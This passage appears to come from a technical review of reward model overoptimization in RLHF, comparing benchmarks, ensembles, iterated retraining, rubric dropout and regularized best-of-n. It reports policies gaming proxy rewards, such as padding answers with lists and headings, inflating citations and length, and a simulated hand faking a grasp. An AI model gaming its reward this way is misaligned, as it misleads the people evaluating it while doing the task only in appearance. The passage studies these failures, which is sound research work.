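Developers usually measure accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with better and worse responses. RewardBench is a widely used example. In its successor, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) observe that progress in evaluating reward models had not brought matching progress in how well the models work in practice.

Several studies have ranked reward models both by benchmark score and by the results of optimizing against them. Wen and colleagues used RewardBench and measured the gold gain from each proxy as a share of the gain from optimizing gold reward directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and compares its rankings with those of two other personalized benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations and judges the selected responses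 by their similarity to a counsellor's own. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the benchmark ranking and the optimization ranking, which is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, in Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PRISM-Personalized, in the same study | 0.09 | 0.14 |
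| Chatbot Arena-Personalized, in the same study | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| *PRMB* | 0.70 | not reported |
| RewardBench 2, in the same study | 0.63 | not reported |

The correlations are not directly comparable, because the studies used different reward models, tasks and gold measures. The highest correlation comes from reward models that differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong. None of them measures whether a benchmark predicts a peak. A proxy can give a better result at a chosen amount of optimization because gold reward rose faster at the start, fell less later, or both.

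Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, come closer by using the whole curve. They ran best-of-n with 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 samples per problem and the answer key as one of two gold measures. For each reward model they calculated a "degree of overoptimization", γ, which is the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They then built 16 benchmarks from similar problems and checked how well each one predicted γ. These are some of the results for one of their two policies, with the answer key as gold:

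| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an unaligned GPT-4 | Pairwise accuracy | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | Correct one must beat all three | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Pairwise accuracy | 0.82 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over all nine pairs | 0.89 |
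| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every correct one must beat every incorrect one | 0.94 |

RewardBench tests mathematics in the way the first row describes. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, while GPT-4's incorrect ones tend to be much longer. A reward model can tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics, so its accuracy is little evidence of how it would rank several solutions by the same policy.

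γ measures the gap between the proxy and gold curves, so a good prediction of γ does not predict the peak. For example, with independent normal noise whose variance equals that of gold reward, gold rises half as fast as proxy and γ is 1, but gold reward never falls. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its correlation with γ. One benchmark had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO results.

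### Equal accuracy with different results

A more direct test of accuracy is to optimize against two reward models with similar accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *R-Align* with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing the better response. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general ability. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

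The reward models' stated reasons suggest an explanation. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether these reasons matched reference explanations of why one response was better. In one example, the reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong reasons for a correct choice.

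| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model's preference for bullet points does not lower its accuracy if the better responses in the benchmark happen to have them. Under optimization, however, the policy can add bullet points to any response, good or bad. The wrong reasons therefore provide evidence about the direction of the error that accuracy does not. But this comparison covers only two reward models, which differ in other ways, and a written reason may not reflect what determined the choice.

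Razin and colleagues deliberately produced a similar mismatch. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between responses from the policy they were about to optimize and comparisons between responses from a public dataset. As the share from the policy rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy on the policy's responses increased from 58.7% to 66.0%, while accuracy on the public responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. A benchmark made of public responses would therefore have given the highest score to the model that was worst at ranking the policy's responses. In their experiments, training a policy with reward models of that kind worked poorly and tended to lower gold reward.

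They also included a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores to different responses. Gold reward rose much more slowly with this model than with several less accurate ones. Across the six models, the increase in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the proxy reward, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the public ones. The perfectly accurate model contributes to the two negative correlations. All three correlations concern how quickly gold reward rises early in training, not where it peaks, and a training run that stops after a fixed number of steps may not distinguish the two.

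### When accuracy carries information about direction

Accuracy is some evidence about the direction of error when the proxies being compared make the same kinds of errors in different amounts. Proxies probably differ in roughly this way when one is trained with more reversed labels, or with more comparisons from the same source. This may be why accuracy worked fairly well for Wen and colleagues even when the test responses came from other models. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the training mixture changed where the errors occurred, and the choice of test responses became important.

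Accuracy is also informative when the test contains the responses that optimization will favour. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and tested which pairs best predicted the results of optimization. The best pairs matched a middling response with a worse one for best-of-n, and with a very good one for PPO, a difference Wen and colleagues attribute to PPO's more aggressive optimization. Under the strictest scoring rule used by Kim and colleagues, a whole item counts as a failure if a single incorrect solution outscores a correct one, much as one overrated response is enough to make best-of-n choose badly. Averaging over the nine pairs would treat that failure as a small one.

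Shang and colleagues modify accuracy measures to weight mistakes according to how much harm they are likely to do in training. In their theory, an error usually does no harm if it leaves a response's proxy reward below the average at the start of training, because the policy will not move toward that response. Such an error can do harm if the response is one of the best. With Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the modified measures usually correlated more strongly with gold results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

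Average accuracy is least informative about rare responses. If a kind of response makes up a share ε of the data, it can add at most ε times its largest error to the average. The proxy can therefore badly overrate a rare response while barely raising the average error, and strong optimization can make the policy return little else. This helps to explain the result of Fluri and colleagues that no fixed level of average error guarantees a good policy for every data distribution. They also show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

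*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in robotics, where the evaluation of a visual reward model hid a failure in the cases that optimization made more common.

In the earlier example with three responses, when the harmful third response appears once in 10,000 samples, the proxy ranks 99.96% of pairs of different responses correctly, but gold reward under best-of-n still peaks. Independent normal noise causes no peak even at an accuracy of 65%.

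The size of the error still affects where the peak occurs. When the harmful response appears once in 10,000 samples instead of once in 50, the peak still occurs, but it comes later and rises from 0.844 to 0.899. The proxy overrates that response by the same amount in both versions.

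## Changing the errors or changing the amount

Existing reward models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. An intervention is a cleaner test because the experimenter decides what to change. Some interventions change the proxy's errors, for example by combining several reward models or retraining one on fresh labels, while others limit the amount of optimization.

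The height of the peak helps distinguish these effects. Stopping earlier can prevent the fall but cannot yield more gold reward than the peak, so an intervention that raises the peak must have changed which responses optimization makes more likely. A smaller fall by the end of training is weaker evidence of such a change, because slower optimization would also produce it.

### Combining several reward models

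An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They then optimized against the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. In half of the main experiments, 25% of the training labels were wrong.

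Under best-of-n, gold reward did not decline at up to 12,500 samples with the minimum or the variance-penalized mean, whether or not the labels were noisy. With the plain mean, gold reward did not decline when the labels were clean, but it peaked and then fell when they were noisy. At 12,500 samples, the ensembles reached up to about 30% more gold reward than the average single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% more with noisy ones.

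The number of samples was the same for every proxy, so the amount of optimization cannot explain these differences. The size of the errors might explain them, because averaging five models cancels some of their individual mistakes. But error size does not easily explain why the minimum succeeded where the mean failed.

Suppose five reward models score each response, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The mean of the five scores then has a mean squared error of 0.2s². The minimum is too low by 1.16s on average and has a mean squared error of 1.80s², which is worse than the s² of a single model. If s is the same for every response, this downward shift is constant and harmless, and the mean is the better proxy. If the models disagree more about some unusual responses, the minimum lowers the scores of those responses most. Its errors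 are still larger than the mean's, but most are underestimates, which give the policy little reason to favour the responses affected.

The noisy runs fit this account, though the account depends on the assumed distribution of errors. Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward responses whose scores were uncertain.

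The PPO results are harder to interpret. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with much less gold reward. The combined method changes both the errors and the amount of optimization, so its success does not show which change mattered. The single proxy with a strong penalty is a cleaner case because the penalty changes only the amount. It prevented the decline but also much of the gain.

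### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble can correct only the mistakes on which its members differ. The score of member m can be written as g + s + uₘ, where g is the gold reward, s is an error that all members share and uₘ is that member's own error. Taking the mean, median or minimum of the scores leaves s unchanged, because the result is g + s plus the mean, median or minimum of the uₘ. A variance penalty does not remove s either, because s adds nothing to the variance between members.

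In the earlier three-response example, suppose five reward models all score the first two responses 0.62 and 0.48, but three of them score the bad third response 0.70 and the other two score it 0.55. The third response's mean score is 0.64, which still ranks it first, but its minimum is 0.55, which ranks it below the best response. If all five models instead score it 0.64, every combination of their scores gives 0.64, and the variance is zero.

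| Samples | Gold, minimum of models that disagree | Gold, mean of models that disagree | Gold, any combination of models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.900 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.466 | 0.466 |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much real reward models have in common. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses from a pool of 16.

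The best-of-n scores show how much error the models share. When the largest reward models chose summaries from 64 candidates, the average gain was 2.21 as scored by the model that chose them, 1.96 as scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 as scored by models from other pretraining runs. So about 0.25 of the apparent gain was particular to one fine-tuning run, and another 0.28 was shared only by models with the same pretraining. Errors common to all 25 models would not show up in this comparison.

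Eisenstein and colleagues then trained a separate policy with PPO for each of several KL penalties. The next table shows results for the smallest proxies, which had 220 million parameters. A larger T5 reward model provided the gold score, and the ensembles used the mean of five scores.

| Task | Proxy | KL penalty at best score | Best gold score | Gold at weakest penalty | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
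| Summaries | Single model | 0.1 | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.39 |
| Summaries | Same pretraining | 0.1 | −0.39 | −1.31 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | Different pretraining | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.82 | 0.47 |
| Dialogue | Single model | 0.1 | 1.43 | −0.35 | 1.78 |
| Dialogue | Same pretraining | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| Dialogue | Different pretraining | 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 0.53 |

The more varied ensembles had a much smaller fall, and their best results came at weaker penalties. The difference in the fall is confounded, because the mean of models that disagree varies less from response to response than a single score does. The same KL penalty therefore keeps the policy closer to the base policy, so the ensemble also reduces the amount of optimization. This affects the best score less, because that score is chosen from all the penalties tested. The best score rose by 0.32 for dialogue but only 0.05 for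 summaries, and the smaller gain could easily come from the gaps between the few penalties tested.

Gold reward still fell with these small proxies even for the most varied ensembles, so all five members shared some of the harmful error. Eisenstein and colleagues identified some of the features involved by comparing the trained policies' responses with the preference data. In dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After training, lists appeared in about half of the responses from the policy trained on the ensemble and from the policies trained on three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

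These changes are unusually direct evidence about direction because they show which responses the shared errors make more common. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples but can all extrapolate the same way far from the data. However, counting lists does not show how much each list lowers gold reward, so the link between the features and the fall in gold reward is an inference. Individual examples support it, such as a wordy, unresponsive answer that every member rated highly.

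### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Fresh labels can correct shared errors because they come from the gold source. In iterated training, the experimenter optimizes a policy, collects comparisons between its responses, trains a new reward model, and optimizes again.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances, measured by d = √KL, add up across rounds. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to gold reward, so the total is

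gold = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The added term is β · d · log k. It doesn't change α, so on their interpretation retraining doesn't address the failures that α captures, such as selecting for noise. In the formula, the peak is k times as far from the base policy as before and k times as high.

The formula itself predicts shrinking benefits when the total distance is fixed. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a single round would peak at a distance of 2.72.

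| Rounds | Predicted gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.24 |

The prediction must eventually fail because log k has no upper limit. If gold reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, optimizing even a perfect proxy cannot yield a gold reward above √2 · d, which is 3.84 here. The formula exceeds that limit at seven rounds. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail once the steps became too short.

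Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied how the new reward model used earlier comparisons and where the next policy started.

The best variant trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted training from the base policy each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and gold reward at a given KL divergence improved. These gains largely levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. This variant is a confounded test of error location because the fourth reward model was trained on four times as much data as the first.

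Another variant trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, which kept the number of comparisons the same. It did somewhat worse between about 50 and 200 nats but still prevented the collapse. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The two rounds also had the same starting policy and proxy size, so the main difference between them was which policy had written the labelled responses.

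This is good evidence that the location of the errors matters, since neither more data nor less optimization explains the improvement at the same KL. It does not fully rule out the size of the errors as an explanation, because that would require testing the first and fourth reward models on one fixed set of responses. Wolf and colleagues instead compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. That comparison cannot detect the direction of the errors, because if gold scores are symmetric around their mean, a proxy that reversed every score would have the same distribution.

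None of these variants cleanly tests the formula by Gao and colleagues. Restarting from the base policy means that distances do not add across rounds, and accumulating comparisons should change β. The variant closest to their assumption, which continued each round from the previous policy, performed worst. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though its reward models used data from every round.

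The formula can explain some of this failure. If every round goes past the distance exp(α/β), where gold reward returns to its starting level, every round makes the policy worse. But the formula assumes that each new policy is as easy to improve as the first. In the experiment, long training had made the policies' responses much less varied, which left little variation for later reward models to act on. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights led to steadier improvement, but it could not restore the runs that had collapsed most severely.

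More rounds of retraining may never remove the problem. Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model stable if retraining it on responses from the policy optimized against it would produce the same reward model. Existing theorems guarantee that repeated retraining converges to a stable model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the responses. PPO does not ensure this, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

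### Dropping parts of a rubric

Some training runs replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks for each response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way on medical and science questions. The proxy judge was a cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold scores. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the same responses to questions from a separate benchmark.

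With the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

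| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

On the science questions, the fall from the peak to step 600 shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. All three runs peaked near step 200. The peaks changed much less than the later scores, so stopping training at the peak would give most of the benefit without dropout. Smaller models showed the same general pattern, although on the medical questions 50% dropout did not improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model's later scores.

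Averaged over the random lists, dropout favours the same responses as the full rubric, apart from a scale factor that the training algorithm mostly removes, but it adds noise. For a response whose advantage over its group comes from criteria with weights wₖ, the variance of the training signal is f(1 − f) times the sum of wₖ²δₖ², where f is the share of criteria dropped and δₖ is how far the response's result on criterion k differs from the group's average. The noise is greatest when the advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so dropout could slow the learning of a narrow trick more than that of a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation rather than a proven mechanism.

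A comparison at step 600 argues against a general slowdown. The next table shows the share of positively weighted criteria that each judge accepted.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Proxy accepts | Gold accepts | Proxy accepts but gold rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 87.7% | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Medical | About 50% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 37.9% |
| Science | None | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
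| Science | About 50% | 88.3% | 53.4% | 34.7% |

The runs took the same number of steps and earned nearly the same proxy score, but gold reward differed by 3.6 points on the medical questions and more than 7 on the science ones. The judge and full rubric were the same, so the proxy's errors on any fixed set of responses did not change. The policies had learned to earn a similar score with different responses, and without dropout the judge's mistakes raised the scores of more of those responses. Of the interventions here, this one comes closest to changing only the direction of error. Its main weaknesses are that nearly every setting had just one training run and that runs with equal steps and proxy scores can still differ in KL divergence.

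The judge's mistakes were also almost all in one direction. It accepted many criteria that the gold judge rejected, but rejected at most 3.1% that the gold judge accepted. Late in training without dropout, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. With 50% dropout, the gains on science questions were largest for criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact.

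Two further changes suggest that the selection of criteria matters. Giving more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differed lowered the late medical gold score to 27.0%, below the run without intervention, although the peak was almost the same. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did. If two criteria state the same requirement and half of the list is dropped at random, both disappear only about a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a pair removes the requirement half of the time. But dropping criteria together also adds noise to the reward, so the gain may not come entirely from the grouping.

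Too much dropout can lower scores. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score by half a point compared with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what made an answer good.

### Updating the reward model from the policy

Collecting fresh labels in every round is expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model during training without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair and trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

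With Llama-3-8B as the policy and RLOO as the reinforcement learning algorithm, R2M raised the win rate on the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval result to 26.4%, so the hidden states contributed useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

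These results cannot show where gold reward peaks because they compare final policies rather than tracking gold reward during optimization. They are also confounded, because R2M changed the proxy's errors and the policy also moved further from the base policy than it did under ordinary RLOO. Part of R2M's training objective widens the score gaps between responses, which makes the policy updates in RLOO larger. Wider gaps cannot explain all of the improvement, since R2M gave a similar improvement with GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group.

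The further movement shows that a policy at a greater KL divergence can be better when the proxy is different. But R2M has no new gold labels to correct a confident mistake, so if the reward model ranks a bad response first, that response becomes the preferred example in the next update. Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that the method allows larger policy updates without overoptimization, but higher final win rates do not establish that, because a policy past its peak can still beat a weaker one.

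### Stopping early and tuning n

Early stopping leaves the proxy and the path unchanged, so the peak stays where it is. In the medical run without dropout, stopping near step 240 would have avoided a loss of about three points of gold reward. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

The right stopping point is hard to find. Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning n needs gold scores for a sample of responses, and the angle-based stopping rule needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards. Both use information about how the errors relate to gold reward, so their success in finding a stopping point is not evidence that the amount of optimization alone caused gold reward to fall.

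In the worst-case problems that Huang, Block and colleagues construct, best-of-n loses at least about 0.17 · ε · √n compared with a good policy, where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy. Quadrupling n doubles this lower bound, and so does doubling ε. When the direction of the error is as bad as possible, reducing its size can therefore offset the effect of more optimization on the bound.

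Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure both the proxy's error and the result by comparisons. Apart from ties, the error is one minus the proxy's accuracy on pairs of base-policy responses, and the result is the win rate against the base policy. They prove that best-of-n with a suitable n achieves the best win rate that this information can guarantee, but that a larger n can still lead to reward hacking. A developer who knows only the accuracy has to choose n to guard against the worst direction of error, even if the actual errors are harmless.

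### Limiting how much any response can gain

Regularized best-of-n draws a large pool of responses but does not always return the one with the highest proxy reward. It limits how much more likely a response can become than it was under the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence. Sriraman and Block use a divergence with a threshold M. It adds up the probability that a policy gives each response beyond M times its base probability, so it is zero for a policy that never exceeds this multiple.

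These methods limit the amount of optimization and also change its path. The ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each base probability by an amount proportional to how far the proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and gives no probability to responses below it. If no response may exceed M times its base probability, the policy with the highest average proxy reward multiplies the probabilities of the top 1/M of the proxy's ranking by M. Neither policy puts nearly all its probability on one rare, overrated response unless the penalty is very weak or the limit very loose.

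The original three-response example shows the difference. The table uses the same proxy throughout and gives, for each method, the setting that maximizes gold reward.

| Method | Best setting | Third response's share | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| Exponential tilting | b ≈ 29 | 7% | 0.862 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Threshold 0.48 | 4% | 0.878 |
| Strict limit on probability | M ≈ 1.96 | 4% | 0.880 |

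The proxy's errors are the same in every row, but the peak's height differs because the methods raise the probability of different responses. All four methods still reach a gold reward of 0.40 if the limit is loose enough. With a strict limit of M = 50, for example, the policy can return the bad third response every time.

Sriraman and Block prove that their regularized method, with a suitable regularization strength, matches the best guarantee for tuned best-of-n and does not get worse as the pool grows. Extra samples then approximate the chosen policy more closely, without making it favor the proxy's top-ranked responses more strongly. The developer has to choose the regularization strength, but no longer has to stop at the right n.

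The practical advantage is less clear. Sriraman and Block point out that in the experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, ordinary best-of-n with the best n mostly outperformed the chi-squared version, giving better results or needing fewer samples. The experiments do not show that the regularized method reliably raises the peak, so its main benefit is protection when n is too large.

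## What the gold score leaves out

The direction of a proxy's error depends on which gold score the experimenter compares it with. If that gold score is wrong for the responses that optimization favours, it can hide a harmful error in the proxy or make a harmless one look harmful.

### How the choice of gold can reverse the result

Let v(y) be the value that people would place on a response y if they understood it fully. The gold score is then g = v + s, where s is its error. Under exponential tilting by the proxy reward r, average gold reward rises at the rate Cov(g, r) and average value at the rate Cov(v, r), so the two slopes differ by Cov(s, r). Errors in the gold score that are unrelated to proxy reward make the curve noisier but do not change its average shape.

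If the gold score and the proxy overrate the same responses, Cov(s, r) is positive, and the gold curve keeps rising after value has started to fall. If the gold score underrates responses that the proxy scores highly, the gold curve can fall while value is still rising.

The earlier three-response example shows how large the effect can be. Gold reward under best-of-n peaked and then fell when the third response was worth 0.40, but rose steadily when it was worth 0.95. Suppose 0.40 and 0.95 are two judges' scores for the same response. The policy, the proxy and the responses are identical, but one judge's curve indicates a harmful error and the other's does not. We can't tell which judge is right without knowing the response's actual value, which neither curve shows.

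### Models as the gold standard

Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a correlation between models from the same pretraining run, so an experimenter who took both the proxy and gold models from one run would miss part of the proxy's error.

A poor gold model can also exaggerate a decline in gold reward. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, gold reward fell more clearly when some of the gold model's training labels were reversed than when none were, so the clearer decline may reflect the gold model's mistakes as much as the proxies'.

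Language model judges raise the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a reward based on a model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases, and that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The survey does not measure the size of these effects. With rubric rewards, a stronger judge that applies the same rubric still gives no credit for a quality the rubric omits.

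When the gold model shares the proxy's errors, a fall in gold reward is stronger evidence about true value than a rise is. The shared errors push the gold curve up, so a fall means that true value is falling too. If the curve rises throughout, the shared errors could account for the rise.

### Curves judged by people

The early curve by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) avoids this problem because people judged the summaries. It shows that overoptimization is not just an artefact of using one model to grade another. Many later studies used models instead of human labelers to save money.

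The cost of collecting human judgements depends on how small a decline the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose a policy's win rate drops from 50% at its peak to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 385 judgements of the policy at each point. A drop from 50% to 47% requires about 4,400. Confirming a collapse therefore takes far fewer human judgements than finding the exact peak.

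Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. They also saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a question-answering setting. Neither observation comes with a human-rated curve, so these observations do little to show where human ratings would peak.

Human judgement is also an imperfect gold standard. Gao and colleagues concede that their experiments capture only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the one between the labels and what people intend. As an example of the latter, they cite a simulated robotic hand that was trained on people's comparisons of its movements and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

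In the formula above, the error s is positive for convincing failures when labelers reward the appearance of a grasp. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same error. If the same labelers judge the results, their scores can rise throughout the optimization even though the hand never holds the ball. Human-rated curves can reveal errors that a reward model adds to its labelers' judgement, but not errors that the labelers make themselves.

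### An answer key in a legal experiment

*Better Call Reward* evaluated Qwen3-8B on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions using an answer key, which does not depend on how convincing a response looks. The proxy was a hand-built formula that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The experimenters trained the model once, for 476 steps, and tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions.

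| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the logged KL stayed below 0.01, but the fall amounts to only 14 questions. Treating the first and last scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 31 percentage points for the true fall. The result is therefore limited evidence that almost any movement away from the base policy could be dangerous.

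The KL values are also hard to reconcile with the measured fall in accuracy. Wahi's bound limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can move from its value under the base policy. For accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, the limit is √(KL/2), or about 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 at step 45. The two checkpoints could therefore differ by at most about 8 points, but the measured fall is 17.

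Chance could explain the rest. The KL values also come from training batches of only four prompts each, not from the held-out questions. The log may also have recorded the average KL per token, as GRPO software commonly does. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5, so a value of 0.00725 per token would mean about 1 nat per response. With a KL that large, the bound easily allows a fall of 17 points. The early checkpoints are therefore poor evidence that a tiny change in the policy can do great harm.

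The later collapse is much clearer. On a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% afterwards. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original had got right, and got only four right that the original had got wrong. Most of these failures were missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, while accuracy among those responses rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. Only about 35 responses had such an answer after training, so that rise could easily be chance.

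The missing answers may be a side effect of the length limit. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. The proxy reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the answer. The experimenters say they cannot tell whether this happened or the model learned not to answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. They do not report how many responses contained an answer at steps 15, 30 and 45, so the same uncertainty applies to the early fall.

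The direction of the proxy's error therefore depended partly on the test conditions. Longer responses earned more proxy reward but were more likely to hit the length limit before reaching their answers. The same proxy might have done much less damage with a higher limit or with the answer placed first.

The result also depends on how the gold score treats a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong, but the score the experimenters tracked during training was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

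| Gold measure, 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Correct minus wrong | 0.100 | 0.034 |

The collapse nearly disappears on the second measure because the model stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. This is why gold reward looked flat in the training log. Both measures use the same answer key, but the difference between them may matter a great deal to someone who wants legal advice.

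A simpler automatic check would have missed the failure. The experimenters tested whether the citations in the model's responses had a plausible form. After training, all 12 case names they extracted passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

### Harm can increase before the peak

A peak in average gold reward is also an unreliable warning of safety failures, because the share of harmful responses follows its own curve. Let H be that share. Under exponential tilting, H changes at the rate

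H · (average proxy reward of harmful responses − average proxy reward of all responses).

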